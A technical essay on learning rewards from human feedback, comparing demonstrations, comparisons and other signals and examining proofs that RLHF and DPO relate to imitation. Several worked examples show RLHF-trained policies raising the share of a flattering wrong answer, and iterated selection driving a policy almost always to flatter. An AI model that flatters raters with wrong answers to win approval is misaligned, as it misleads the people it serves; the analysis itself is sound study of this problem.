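P(ξ₁ | r) = exp(β r(ξ₁)) / [exp(β r(ξ₁)) + exp(β r(ξ₂))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(ξ₁) − r(ξ₂)]))

which is the Bradley–Terry model with the gap in scores multiplied by β. For a demonstration ξ_d, each option again grounds to itself, but the choice set is Ξ, every behaviour the person could have demonstrated:

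P(ξ_d | r) = exp(β r(ξ_d)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ)), summed over all ξ in Ξ

The two numerators have the same form, and the denominators differ only in their options, because a rater chooses between two texts while a writer chooses among all the texts they could have written. In both cases, the learner starts with a probability for each candidate reward, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that reward, and rescales the results to sum to one.

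The formula covers inverse reinforcement learning but not behaviour cloning, which never uses a reward. The earlier writers gave answers A, B and C in proportions of 60/30/10. A learner that infers rewards from their answers and then samples by the Boltzmann rule, with the same β, reproduces those proportions and is indistinguishable from a clone, whereas one that maximises the same rewards always writes A. So Jeon's team unifies the two kinds of data by treating demonstrations as evidence about a reward, as RLHF already treats ratings, while Christiano, in his remark, unifies them by treating everything as copying.

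### One demonstration against one comparison

An invented example shows how much each kind of data narrows the possible rewards. A robot can cross a room by route X, Y or Z. The learner knows that the person values one route at 2, another at 1 and the third at 0, but not which is which, so there are six candidate rewards, all equally likely at the start. In this example, β is 1.

If the person demonstrates X, the probability of that choice is e² / (e² + e + 1), or 67%, under a reward that ranks X first, 24% under one that ranks it second, and 9% under one that ranks it last. If the person instead compares X with Y and picks X, the probability depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 88% if X leads by two points, 73% if it leads by one, 27% if it trails by one, and 12% if it trails by two.

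| Candidate reward, best route first | Before | After a demonstration of X | After picking X over Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 17% | 33% | 24% |
| X, Z, Y | 17% | 33% | 29% |
| Y, X, Z | 17% | 12% | 9% |
| Z, X, Y | 17% | 12% | 24% |
| Y, Z, X | 17% | 5% | 4% |
| Z, Y, X | 17% | 5% | 9% |
| X is the best route | 33% | 67% | 54% |

The demonstration is stronger evidence because the person chose X over two alternatives instead of one. After the comparison, the chance that Z is the best route is still one in three, because Z was not an option.

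If the person never erred, the demonstration would leave two of the six candidates and the comparison would leave three. The gap widens with the number of routes: a perfect demonstration of one route out of eight leaves an eighth of the possible rankings, and narrowing them that far with comparisons would take at least three. But more perfect demonstrations of the same crossing would only repeat the first and never show whether the person prefers Y to Z, whereas further comparisons can rank all the routes.

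Jeon and colleagues found this pattern in simulation. Their learner asked an error-free simulated person up to ten questions about navigating coloured grids. They then tested the reward it had inferred on grids it had not seen. Demonstrations narrowed the candidate rewards quickly and then levelled off, while comparisons worked more slowly but eventually narrowed them further. When the learner could ask for whichever type of feedback would help more, it began with demonstrations and later switched to comparisons. Developers of language models usually follow the same order, although they use demonstrations to train a policy rather than to infer a reward.

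The advantage of demonstrations depends on how well people demonstrate. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) used simulations and a user study and found that comparisons become more informative than demonstrations when the person acts very suboptimally, even if the rationality level β is the same for both.

### Corrections, off switches, thumbs and scores

For other kinds of feedback, the choice set and the grounding are harder to define. Suppose a person pushes a moving robot arm away from a laptop. Jeon's team takes the options to be all the pushes the person could have given. Each push grounds to the arm's original path, bent smoothly through the point the push would move the arm to, with both ends held in place. The learner infers that the person prefers the bent path to the paths other pushes would have produced, and can apply this preference to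 later movements.

Switching a robot off also fits the scheme easily. The options are to press the switch or do nothing. Pressing grounds to what the robot has done so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing grounds to whatever the robot was about to do. If carrying on is three points worse than stopping, a person with β = 1 presses the switch 95% of the time. A person who watches and leaves the switch alone is probably content with what comes next, so doing nothing is evidence too. Jeon and colleagues extend the scheme to spoken instructions and to the state of a room before the robot arrives, since shoes lined up by a door suggest that somebody wanted them there.

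Thumbs-up and thumbs-down fit only after a change. The literal reading treats a thumbs-up as a reward of +1 and a thumbs-down as −1. However, people judge a learner against what they expected of it, as the designers of COACH assumed. Jeon's team therefore grounds a thumbs-up to what the robot did and a thumbs-down to what the person had expected it to do. This turns the rating into a comparison with an invisible rival:

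P(thumbs-up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(what it did) − r(what was expected)]))

The modeller now has something new to guess, because nobody records what the rater expected.

Numerical scores fit this view less well. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) use Jeon's notation to write a rating from 1 to 10 as a choice among ten scores, each of which grounds to the behaviour being rated. All ten options therefore have the same reward, so the Boltzmann rule gives each a probability of one in ten, whatever the behaviour was like. A learner that applied the rule literally would learn nothing from a score of 9. Metz and colleagues instead require the reward to equal the score, and fit it by ordinary regression.

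White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give scores a choice rule of their own. They scale a clip's predicted total reward R to lie between 0 and 1, and divide that range into bands, one for each label. If label i covers the band from bᵢ to bᵢ₊₁, its probability is proportional to

exp(−k(R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁))

where a higher k means a more consistent rater. Take four equal bands, a clip at R = 0.6, and k = 20. The rater calls the clip "good" 62% of the time, "bad" 23%, "very good" 14% and "very bad" 1%.

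This has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann rule, but Jeon's chooser picks the option that leads to the best behaviour, while White's rater picks the label that describes the behaviour most accurately, so "very bad" is a good choice for a very bad clip. A score is a human choice that a network can copy, but it isn't a choice of robot behaviour, which the formalism requires. Scores also carry information that comparisons leave out. White and colleagues point out that a rater who can only compare two poor clips can't say that both are bad.

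### Copying a verdict and interpreting it

A model can learn to predict a rater's verdicts even if those verdicts don't fully show what the rater wants. In the Boltzmann rule, β and r appear only as a product, so even a model that predicts the verdicts perfectly can't use them to separate r from β.

Suppose a rater picks one answer over another 88% of the time. The rater may see a gap of two points and have a β of 1, or see a gap of one point and have a β of 2. Both raters would make the same choices equally often, so no number of ratings can distinguish them. Reversing the sign of both numbers gives a third rater, who wants the opposite but makes the same choices equally often, because they reliably pick what they want least. A model that copies the rater's choices is equally accurate in all three cases, but an inference that the rater wants the answer they usually pick is right in the first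 two and backwards in the third. The modeller excludes the third rater by assuming that β is positive, which is sensible for people but doesn't come from the ratings.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, work out what a reward model learns if its assumption about raters is correct. They suppose that each rater has an "implicit preference distribution" p* over outputs, and picks y₁ over y₂ with probability p*(y₁) / (p*(y₁) + p*(y₂)). They prove that ordinary reward-model training, at its optimum, gives scores whose exponentials are proportional to p*. Three answers with scores of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to a p* of about 9%, 24% and 67%. No rater wrote answers in those proportions, so p* is an interpretation of their choices between pairs. If raters choose by some other rule, which Dumoulin and colleagues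 call annotator misspecification, the resulting policies can be badly tuned.

Raters in the earlier example preferred a flattering wrong answer. They may enjoy flattery, or they may want correct answers and have missed the error. The talk *Preference Learning in Alignment* similarly notes that a rater's preference between summaries may depend on facts about the rater that the reward model isn't given. A model can copy the ratings without distinguishing a taste for flattery from a missed error. A policy that maximises the copied scores will produce flattery in either case, which serves the raters only if they want flattery.

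The harm done by a wrong interpretation depends on the error. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a simulated short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a better one is out of view, and a learner that assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the nearby reward is about as good. Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that overestimating β can be very damaging, and recommends measuring it separately for each kind of feedback. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) construct tiny biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. More encouragingly, they also identify reasonable conditions under which that error grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the person.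 Under those conditions, better models of people would reliably give more accurate inferred rewards.

### Options the person never had

If demonstrations and comparisons differ only in the choice set, a mistake about the choice set can lead to wrong conclusions about what a person prefers. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy bag of peanuts without noticing a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

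Suppose the person's true order of preference for the three routes is X, Y, Z, but they don't know that X exists and so take Y. A learner that knows the person was choosing between Y and Z raises the probability of the true order from 17% to 24%. One that wrongly assumes all three routes were options lowers it to 12%. One that wrongly assumes the options were X and Y lowers it to 9%, because it treats the choice as a rejection of the best route in favour of the only alternative.

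Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in which a robot learned from one demonstration how much a person minded lava and long journeys. The robot could have a wrong list of the options available to the person, and the researchers measured regret, the reward lost by using that list instead of the right one. Median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. Average regret was 0.23 when the robot's list included all the person's options plus a better one. It rose to 2.06 when the list also omitted some of the person's options. A few cases with very high regret account for that average, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In such cases the demonstration can be the worst option on the robot's list, and the robot then infers that the person wants the opposite of what they really want.

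Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large choice set, but this is hard in practice. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) objects that Jeon's treatment of demonstrations is not generally usable as it stands, because it needs a huge or infinite set of options. Metz and colleagues instead used a very small choice set, training on each demonstration as a comparison between the demonstrated behaviour and random behaviour. This worked well enough, though the demonstrator surely never considered behaving randomly.

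Comparisons largely avoid the problem because the options are on the screen, although a rater who skims the second answer has a smaller choice set than the modeller thinks. They also avoid a difficulty with near-duplicates. The Boltzmann rule implies that adding an option never changes the odds between two others, an assumption that Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* calls independence of irrelevant alternatives. The standard counterexample is a commuter who is equally happy to drive or take a red bus. If an identical blue bus is added, the rule predicts that the commuter will take a bus two-thirds of the time, but a real commuter would still drive half the time. The same difficulty arises when people write answers, because every answer has many near-identical rewordings. If one answer has a hundred equally good wordings and another has one, the rule predicts that people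 will write the first a hundred times as often, even if they value both equally.

### What no amount of data can settle

Even with the right choice set and unlimited data, a learner may be unable to tell some rewards apart. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which rewards cannot be distinguished using each kind of data. These differ between demonstrations and comparisons, so the choice set matters more than one might think from its small part in the formula.

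A robot whose errands all begin and end in the hall might earn ten points each time it enters the kitchen and lose ten each time it leaves. The gains and losses cancel over a whole errand, so complete demonstrations look the same with or without this rule. This is a simple form of potential shaping, and Skalse and colleagues prove that even demonstrations with Boltzmann noise can't reveal it. Comparisons of short clips can, because a clip that stops in the kitchen includes the gain but not the later loss. This assumes raters judge a clip only by the reward within it, not by where the robot seems to be heading.

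In theory, a learner can work out the whole reward from noisy comparisons of clips, except the reward for events that can never happen. It learns less from error-free comparisons. If a person always picks X over Y and Y over Z, the learner can infer the order of the three but not the gaps between them, so it can't tell whether Y is better than a coin toss between X and Z. If the person sometimes errs, they pick Y over X more often when the two are close, so the learner can infer the size of the gap from the error rate. This works only if the errors follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, with a known β, and each pair comes up many times.

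Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the learner needs only the best policy for the environment in which it learned, because the rewards it can't tell apart usually lead to the same behaviour there. Consistent with this, Metz and colleagues found that in a simulated humanoid task, rewards learned from demonstrations correlated poorly with the true reward, yet robots trained on them performed almost as well as the experts.

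Rewards that lead to the same demonstrations can differ once conditions change. Suppose a robot slips half the time it crosses an icy bridge. A reward of +10 for a safe crossing and −10 for a slip averages zero, as does a reward of zero for both, so the two lead to the same demonstrations. Once the ice melts, the robot always crosses safely and the rewards differ by ten points. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on where an action leads, a reward learned from demonstrations can be almost anything wherever the effects of actions change. This weakens Arora and Doshi's argument that an inferred reward is useful because it carries over to somewhat different settings.

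### Explanation or redescription

The formalism lets the modeller choose the options and the grounding, so it can accommodate a great deal. When the literal reading of thumbs-down failed, Jeon's team changed the grounding. Jeon's team models a demonstration as one choice of a whole path, while *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which still uses the framework, models it as a series of choices of single actions. Being able to write a kind of feedback in this form is therefore weak evidence that people really choose that way.

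NeurIPS reviewers of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) made related complaints. One wrote that the best formalisms reveal something new, as the layout of the periodic table does, and that this one had revealed no new method. Another asked what the framework let anyone do or think that they couldn't before, and suspected that researchers had treated the kinds of feedback separately because each needs its own efficient representation. A third objected that the framework ignores the effort of giving feedback, since driving is easy to demonstrate but flying a helicopter is easier to judge than to demonstrate.

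Jeon and colleagues replied with new experiments, including one on a source of information they had noticed while developing the framework. When a person can either push a robot or switch it off, their choice between the two is also evidence of what they want. In a simulated grid with lava, every available push risked sending the robot through the lava, so the person switched it off. A learner that took the rejected pushes into account became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the switch. This result persuaded the referee who had wanted a periodic table, and NeurIPS accepted the paper partly because of it.

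This answers the charge that the framework is only a redescription, since it led its designers to evidence that learners had been ignoring. But the simulated people in the experiment chose between pushing the robot and switching it off by the same Boltzmann rule that the learner assumed. When Jeon's team simulated people who chose between the two at random, a learner that treated the choice as evidence did worse, and the team advises dropping the assumption for such people. One referee had suggested an experiment with human participants to find out how they actually choose which kind of feedback to give.

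## The mathematical argument that preference optimisation is imitation

Jeon and colleagues describe demonstrations and ratings with one formula, but the formula covers only the data and leaves open what to call the policy that RLHF trains on them. Several recent papers address this question with proofs, and some conclude that the policy is itself an imitator. The proofs build on the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which Rafailov and colleagues rearranged to derive DPO.

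### From a reward to a classification loss

Taking the logarithm of the exact solution and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The total Z(x) is too large to compute, but it is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between their rewards. Let y_w be the answer the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected, and let σ be the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Putting the rearranged reward into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

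L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ) ]

In the three-answer example, the RLHF optimum at β = 1 gave answers A, B and C probabilities of 28%, 38% and 34%, compared with 60%, 30% and 10% under the reference policy. The flattering answer C has 3.43 times its reference probability, and the short correct answer A has 0.46 times. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.23 and −0.77, which differ by 2, the raters' true gap between C and A. The policy's probabilities, taken relative to the reference policy's, therefore predict the raters' choices exactly as the reward model did.

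The rearrangement also loses no generality. Rafailov's team proves that, under mild assumptions, one can put any reward in the rearranged form by adding the same amount to the scores of all the answers to a question. This is harmless because only the differences between those scores matter.

DPO is behaviour cloning of the rater's choices, because it is supervised learning on records of those choices. Its loss can fall while the model becomes less likely to produce the chosen answer. Suppose the model initially gives both answers a probability of 10%, and training lowers the chosen one to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. At β = 1, the predicted probability of the rater's choice rises from 50% to 83%. The 14 percentage points that the two answers lose go to answers the rater never saw.

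Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update depends on how wrongly the policy ranks the two answers. At β = 1, the update has a weight of 0.88 if the policy scores the rejected answer two points above the chosen one, and 0.12 if it scores the rejected answer two points below. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. They presented preference learning as an alternative to copying people. For example, they argued that a model should learn about a misconception that half of people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers.

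### Reward modelling as cloning the chosen answers

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, make a stronger claim, which is that RLHF imitates the answers that raters choose. Their proof starts by turning a reward model with parameters φ into a policy:

π_φ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r_φ(x, y)) / Z_φ(x)

They call this an energy-based policy. It is the exact RLHF solution with β = 1, but computing Z_φ(x) would make it far too slow to run.

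Next, they clone the chosen answers with this policy, treating them as demonstrations. Behaviour cloning minimises −E[log π_φ(y_w | x)]. The reference probability of y_w does not depend on φ, so it drops out and leaves

E[ −r_φ(x, y_w) + log Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r_φ(x, y)) ]

with the sum running over every possible text y. To get rid of the sum, Xiao and colleagues replace π_ref with a distribution that gives a probability of one half to each of the two answers the rater saw. Apart from a constant, the loss is now

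−r_φ(x, y_w) + log[ exp(r_φ(x, y_w)) + exp(r_φ(x, y_l)) ] = −log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) )

which is exactly the loss that RLHF uses to train its reward model.

The last step turns the energy-based policy into one that can run. An ordinary policy π_θ learns to match it by minimising KL(π_θ ‖ π_φ). Writing out the divergence gives

KL(π_θ ‖ π_φ) = KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) − E[ r_φ(x, y) ] + log Z_φ(x)

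with y drawn from π_θ. Since Z_φ(x) does not depend on θ, making this small is the same as maximising the RLHF objective at β = 1. Xiao and colleagues describe RLHF's reinforcement learning stage as distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. For other values of β they divide the reward by β in the distillation target. The policy then matches a sharper or flatter version of the clone, and their formal proposition covers only β = 1.

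### The half-and-half step

Every step of this proof is exact except the one that replaces the reference policy with two answers, and the three-answer example shows how much that approximation matters.

Suppose pairs of answers come from the 60/30/10 reference policy and raters pick a winner from each. Both answers are A in 36% of pairs, so A always wins those. Another 36% pair A with B, and A wins 27% of them. A further 12% pair A with C, and A wins 12% of them. A's share of all winners is therefore 0.36 + 0.36 × 0.27 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 47%, and the same calculation for B and C gives 37% and 16%. An energy-based policy that cloned these winners exactly would need to score B 0.45 above A and C 0.71 above A. But minimising the reward model's loss, given enough comparisons, recovers the raters' true gaps of 1 and 2, which lead to a 28/38/34 policy. No choice of β makes the two policies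 match, because the RLHF policy's gaps always stay in the ratio of 1 to 2.

The error comes from the logarithm. Both answers in a pair are drawn from the reference policy, so the average of exp(r) over the pair is an unbiased estimate of Z(x). But the loss uses the logarithm of that average, which with only two draws is too low on average. At the true scores, log Z(x) is 0.77, while the two-answer estimate averages 0.60. The shortfall grows as the scores spread out, so the sampled loss penalises large gaps too lightly, and minimising it produces larger gaps than exact cloning would.

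Showing the rater more answers at once reduces the error. If raters choose one answer from lists of four, with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, the winners split 38/40/22. As the lists get longer, the split approaches 28/38/34.

| | A: short, correct | B: long, correct | C: flattering, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Rejected from pairs | 73% | 23% | 4% |
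| Chosen from pairs | 47% | 37% | 16% |
| Chosen from lists of four | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Chosen from an endless list | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| RLHF optimum, β = 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% |

So a version of Xiao's claim holds exactly. At β = 1, RLHF imitates the answers raters would choose from an endless list of the reference policy's outputs. But real raters choose from two answers, or perhaps nine, and in this example RLHF's optimum has twice as much flattery as the answers raters choose from pairs.

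The "expert" in this proof is also unusual. A driving model trained by cloning copies someone who drove, but no person wrote answers in the proportions 47/37/16, because a model wrote them and people selected from them. If the model had instead produced A, B and C in the proportions 10/30/60, the same raters with the same tastes would have chosen them in the proportions 4/23/73. The expert's behaviour would have changed, but the score gaps would still have been 1 and 2, so the data record people's rule for choosing between answers.

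For their main benchmarks, Xiao and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which people neither wrote nor rated the answers. Various models wrote four answers to each of its 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 scored them. The chosen answer is the one with the top score, and the rejected answer is a random pick from the other three.

### Forward and reverse divergence

Xiao's proof uses the KL divergence in both orders. Write p for the target distribution and π for the policy:

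Forward: KL(p ‖ π) = Σ p(y) log[p(y) / π(y)]

Reverse: KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / p(y)]

The forward divergence averages over the target's answers and becomes infinite if the policy never gives an answer that the target sometimes gives. The reverse divergence averages over the policy's answers and becomes infinite if the policy sometimes gives an answer that the target never gives. Both are zero only when the policy equals the target, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, minimising either one produces the same policy.

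The choice between forward and reverse KL does matter when the policy cannot match the target, as with the commuters who take either main roads all the way or back roads all the way. A model that chooses at the roundabout without knowing how it got there can't reproduce both habits. Under forward KL, the best policy chooses at random each time, so half of its trips follow routes that nobody drove. Its forward divergence is log 2, or 0.69, and its reverse divergence is infinite. Under reverse KL, the best policy sends every car along main roads, or every car along back roads, which gives a reverse divergence of 0.69 and an infinite forward divergence. Forward KL therefore gives a policy that covers all the behaviour in the data but adds some that isn't there, while reverse KL gives one that reproduces some of the behaviour in the data and omits the rest.

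Behaviour cloning uses forward KL because that requires only samples from the target. Reverse KL requires a score for whatever the policy produces, which a reward model can supply.

Xiao and colleagues use this difference to explain why fine-tuning on the chosen answers works less well than RLHF. They argue that fine-tuning spreads probability over every answer in the data and gives too much to rare ones, while RLHF concentrates on answers with high reward. This is plausible for real networks with limited data. But the order of the divergence can explain only part of the difference in results, because the two methods also have different targets. In the three-answer example, with unlimited data and a policy that can match any target, fine-tuning on the winners gives 47/37/16 and RLHF gives 28/38/34.

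### A method built to imitate the chosen answers

Xiao's team went on to design a training method from the imitation view, called direct imitation learning (DIL). It aims to minimise the reverse divergence from the chosen answers without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. Let ρ(y) be the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference policy's. The default version of the loss is

L(θ) = E[ −ρ(y_w) + ½ ρ(y_l)² ]

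If y_l were a fresh sample from the reference policy, this loss would be lowest when the policy matched the chosen answers exactly. Xiao and colleagues instead use the rejected answers, because they want to make those less likely, and report that this works well in practice. But raters rarely reject C in the three-answer example, so it makes up only 4% of the rejected answers, compared with 10% of the reference policy's. Because the rejected answers underrepresent C, minimising the loss raises its probability too far. The policy with the lowest loss is 27/39/34, so a method designed to copy the chosen answers would end up almost exactly at the RLHF optimum.

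Xiao's team compared DIL with DPO, six related methods and plain SFT on six benchmarks. DIL had the highest score on all six with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and on four with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. It led the runner-up by less than a percentage point in all but one of these ten cases. The differences were larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which preference training often lowers scores. The Llama model scored 46.3% after SFT, 38.7% after DPO and 49.0% after DIL. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to DPO lowering the probability of chosen answers, which fell least under DIL.

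They also trained a smaller model on human preferences and asked GPT-4 to compare its answers with the ones raters had chosen. DIL won 60% of the comparisons on summaries and 65% on dialogue, while DPO won 58% and 59%. A model that copied the chosen answers perfectly would win half. Some of the wins above half may come from concentrating on the better chosen answers, as reverse KL encourages, but a policy that optimises the preference itself would also be expected to win more than half.

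### RLHF as maximum likelihood

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a cleaner result, but about a different kind of imitation. Any policy can serve as a reward model if each answer's score is its log-probability under that policy. The key assumption is that the reward models available to RLHF are exactly those that can be made this way.

Their Theorem 2.2 assumes an objective that has no reference policy and rewards the policy for keeping its answers varied. Let π̂ be the policy whose log-probabilities, used as scores in the Bradley–Terry model, make the recorded comparisons most likely. RLHF fits its reward model with the same loss over the same set of scoring functions, so it finds the same scores, r = log π̂. Its reinforcement learning stage then minimises the reverse divergence from the distribution exp(r)/Z. This distribution is π̂, because exp(log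 π̂) = π̂ and the probabilities already sum to one. The policy can match it exactly, so RLHF produces the same policy that direct fitting finds in one step.

Theorem 2.3 includes the reference policy again. The learned reward r is now log(π_DPO / π_ref), where π_DPO is the policy with the lowest DPO loss. The reinforcement learning stage targets π_ref × exp(r), which equals π_DPO, so RLHF and DPO give the same result. This version also assumes that the network can represent the policies with the lowest losses.

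For the three-answer example, Theorem 2.2 gives 9/24/67, which Dumoulin and colleagues would call the raters' implicit preference distribution. Theorem 2.3 gives 28/38/34. Neither matches the 47/37/16 split of the chosen answers, because the likelihood in Swamy's title is that of the comparisons. The theorems show that RLHF finds the policy that best predicts which button raters press. This makes RLHF a way of cloning raters with a model that can also write, but it doesn't make the model's writing a copy of anyone's.

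A revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to ICLR 2026, extends both theorems to cases with several equally good solutions. It credits Xiao and colleagues with a similar account of RLHF's two stages. The equivalence is an idealisation, since two-stage training still outperformed direct fitting when Swamy's team compared them under conditions close to the theorems' assumptions.

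### Imitation as reinforcement learning

Other proofs go in the opposite direction and present the copying of demonstrations as reinforcement learning. The simplest applies to any SFT. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that the gradient of SFT contains a hidden reward, and *GFT* (2026) sets out the derivation. For a demonstrated answer y*, the SFT update is

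∇ log π(y*) = E[ (1 / π(y)) × 1[y = y*] × ∇ log π(y) ]

where y is an answer drawn from the policy, and 1[y = y*] equals 1 if the answer matches the demonstration word for word and 0 otherwise. This is a standard reinforcement learning update with an extra weight of 1/π(y). If the policy gives the demonstrated answer one time in a million, it earns a reward once in a million attempts, with a weight of a million.

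Those two factors always cancel, so the identity holds for every demonstration, good or bad, and can't show that SFT optimises for anything people value. Wu's team uses the identity to argue that the hidden reward may be why SFT generalises less well than reinforcement learning. To address this, they reweight the training with the model's own token probabilities.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, get a more informative result from filtered demonstrations, where someone has thrown out the failures. Let R(y) be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Reinforcement learning maximises the policy's average reward J(θ), which can also be written as an average over data from a reference policy. Because z is never less than 1 + log z,

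J(θ) = E[ (π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)) × R(y) ] ≥ E[ R(y) × log π_θ(y) ] + constant

The right-hand side sums the log-probabilities of only the successes, which is the SFT objective on filtered data. Raising it therefore raises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. Qin and Springenberg note that this connection is old in reinforcement learning but think that researchers on large models have underused it.

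The lower bound is exact when the policy equals the reference policy, and it gets looser as the two diverge. Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two levers, where the left one succeeds half the time and the right one always does. If the data come from someone who pulls each equally often, two-thirds of the successes used the right lever, so a policy that imitates the successes pulls it 67% of the time and succeeds 83% of the time. The best policy always pulls the right lever and always succeeds, but its bound is minus infinity because it gives zero probability to the third of recorded successes that used the left lever.

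If the clone plays and a new clone learns only from its successes, the share of right pulls rises to 80%, and a second repetition raises it to 89%. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes the related point that training a language model without negative examples keeps the policy close to its data, which limits its progress until it generates new data.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving more weight to successes that the current policy favours. They report 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and better results than standard SFT on the same data. Wu's team found a smaller benefit in its own tests for *On the Generalization of SFT*, where the weighted version averaged 31.9 over five mathematics benchmarks and SFT averaged 30.3.

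If the filter is a person's approval, one round of this procedure is both behaviour cloning and a step of preference optimisation. Fine-tuning on the winners of the three-answer comparisons gives 47/37/16. If raters then compare pairs from the new policy, a second round gives about 33/42/24 and a third gives 21/44/35. With enough rounds, the policy almost always answers C. Each round imitates its data accurately, but the data move further from what the writers wrote because raters select again in each round.

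### Demonstrations as comparisons

Preference optimisation can also be used to train a model on demonstrations. In SPIN, a method from 2024, the model answers a question that a person has already answered. SPIN then trains the model with the DPO loss, always treating the person's answer as the winner and the model's as the loser, so no rater is involved. Metz and colleagues similarly compared demonstrations with random behaviour, but SPIN's losing answers improve along with the model.

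Swamy and colleagues prove that a simplified, linear version of SPIN makes the same updates as SFT on average. Suppose the writers give answers A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, while the model currently gives them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. The writers' answer always wins the comparison, so A wins 60% of comparisons and loses 20%, and its probability goes up. C wins 10% and loses 50%, so its probability goes down, and B's stays the same. SFT makes the same adjustments without any losing answers, because probabilities must sum to one and raising the writers' answers lowers whatever the model produces too often. The part of the linear update that comes from the model's own answers averages to zero: E[∇ log π(y)] = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0. The real SPIN weights its comparisons unequally, as DPO does, so its individual updates differ from SFT's.

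Both methods can also be read as inferring a reward. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) learns a reward and a policy together from demonstrations, and finds that SPIN coincides with one version of this approach. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that SFT is a special case of an inverse reinforcement learning method, and that a fine-tuned model contains an implicit reward for every token. They extract this reward and use it for further reinforcement learning, which improves how well the model follows instructions without new human data.

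SPIN stops changing the model once its answers are split 60/30/10, because the winning and losing answers then have the same distribution. DPO, with the same loss and the same 60/30/10 split as its reference policy, moves the model to 28/38/34. The results differ because the winning answer in SPIN is one a person wrote, while in DPO it is one a person preferred to another of the model's answers.

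## The view that seeking approval differs in kind from copying people

Preference learning exists largely because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. The raters who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip would have struggled to steer it through one, but they could tell which of two clips looked more like a backflip.

Some researchers conclude that copying people and seeking their approval differ in kind. They can accept that a reward model is a copy of a rater, and that the proofs connecting the two kinds of training are correct, because their claim is about the trained policy. An imitator does what it predicts a person would do, whereas an approval-seeker does what it predicts a person would approve of, which may be something no person would have done.

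### Doing and approving

Christiano calls the two designs mimicry and approval-direction. For an agent in state s, they amount to

Mimicry: take action a with probability P(the person does a | s)

Approval-direction: take the action a with the highest E[the person's rating of a | s]

In the three-answer example, an agent that imitates the writers reproduces their 60/30/10 split, one directed by the raters' approval always gives C, and RLHF lies between the two.

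Christiano's *Against mimicry* shows how seeking approval and copying people can conflict. A person stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds, succeeding 95% of the time and toppling the pile the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can topple them just as the person does. On several natural measures, its best imitation of the person is to topple the blocks every time. Toppling gives it a 5% chance of matching what the person does, compared with none for slow stacking. An evaluator who sees one attempt, equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, correctly guesses whose it was 97.5% of the time if the robot always topples the blocks, and every time if it always stacks them slowly. The reverse KL divergence from the person's behaviour is log 20, or about 3.0, if the robot always topples the blocks, but infinite if it has any chance of stacking them slowly.

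An approval-seeker avoids this problem, since anyone would rate a slowly built tower above a heap of blocks. Christiano therefore suggests falling back on maximising either an inferred reward or a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour.

The conflict depends partly on how the modeller describes the behaviour. If the modeller records only whether the tower stood, a slow success counts as a success, and the best imitation succeeds 95% of the time. But the modeller has then already decided that speed doesn't matter, which is a judgement about what the person would accept.

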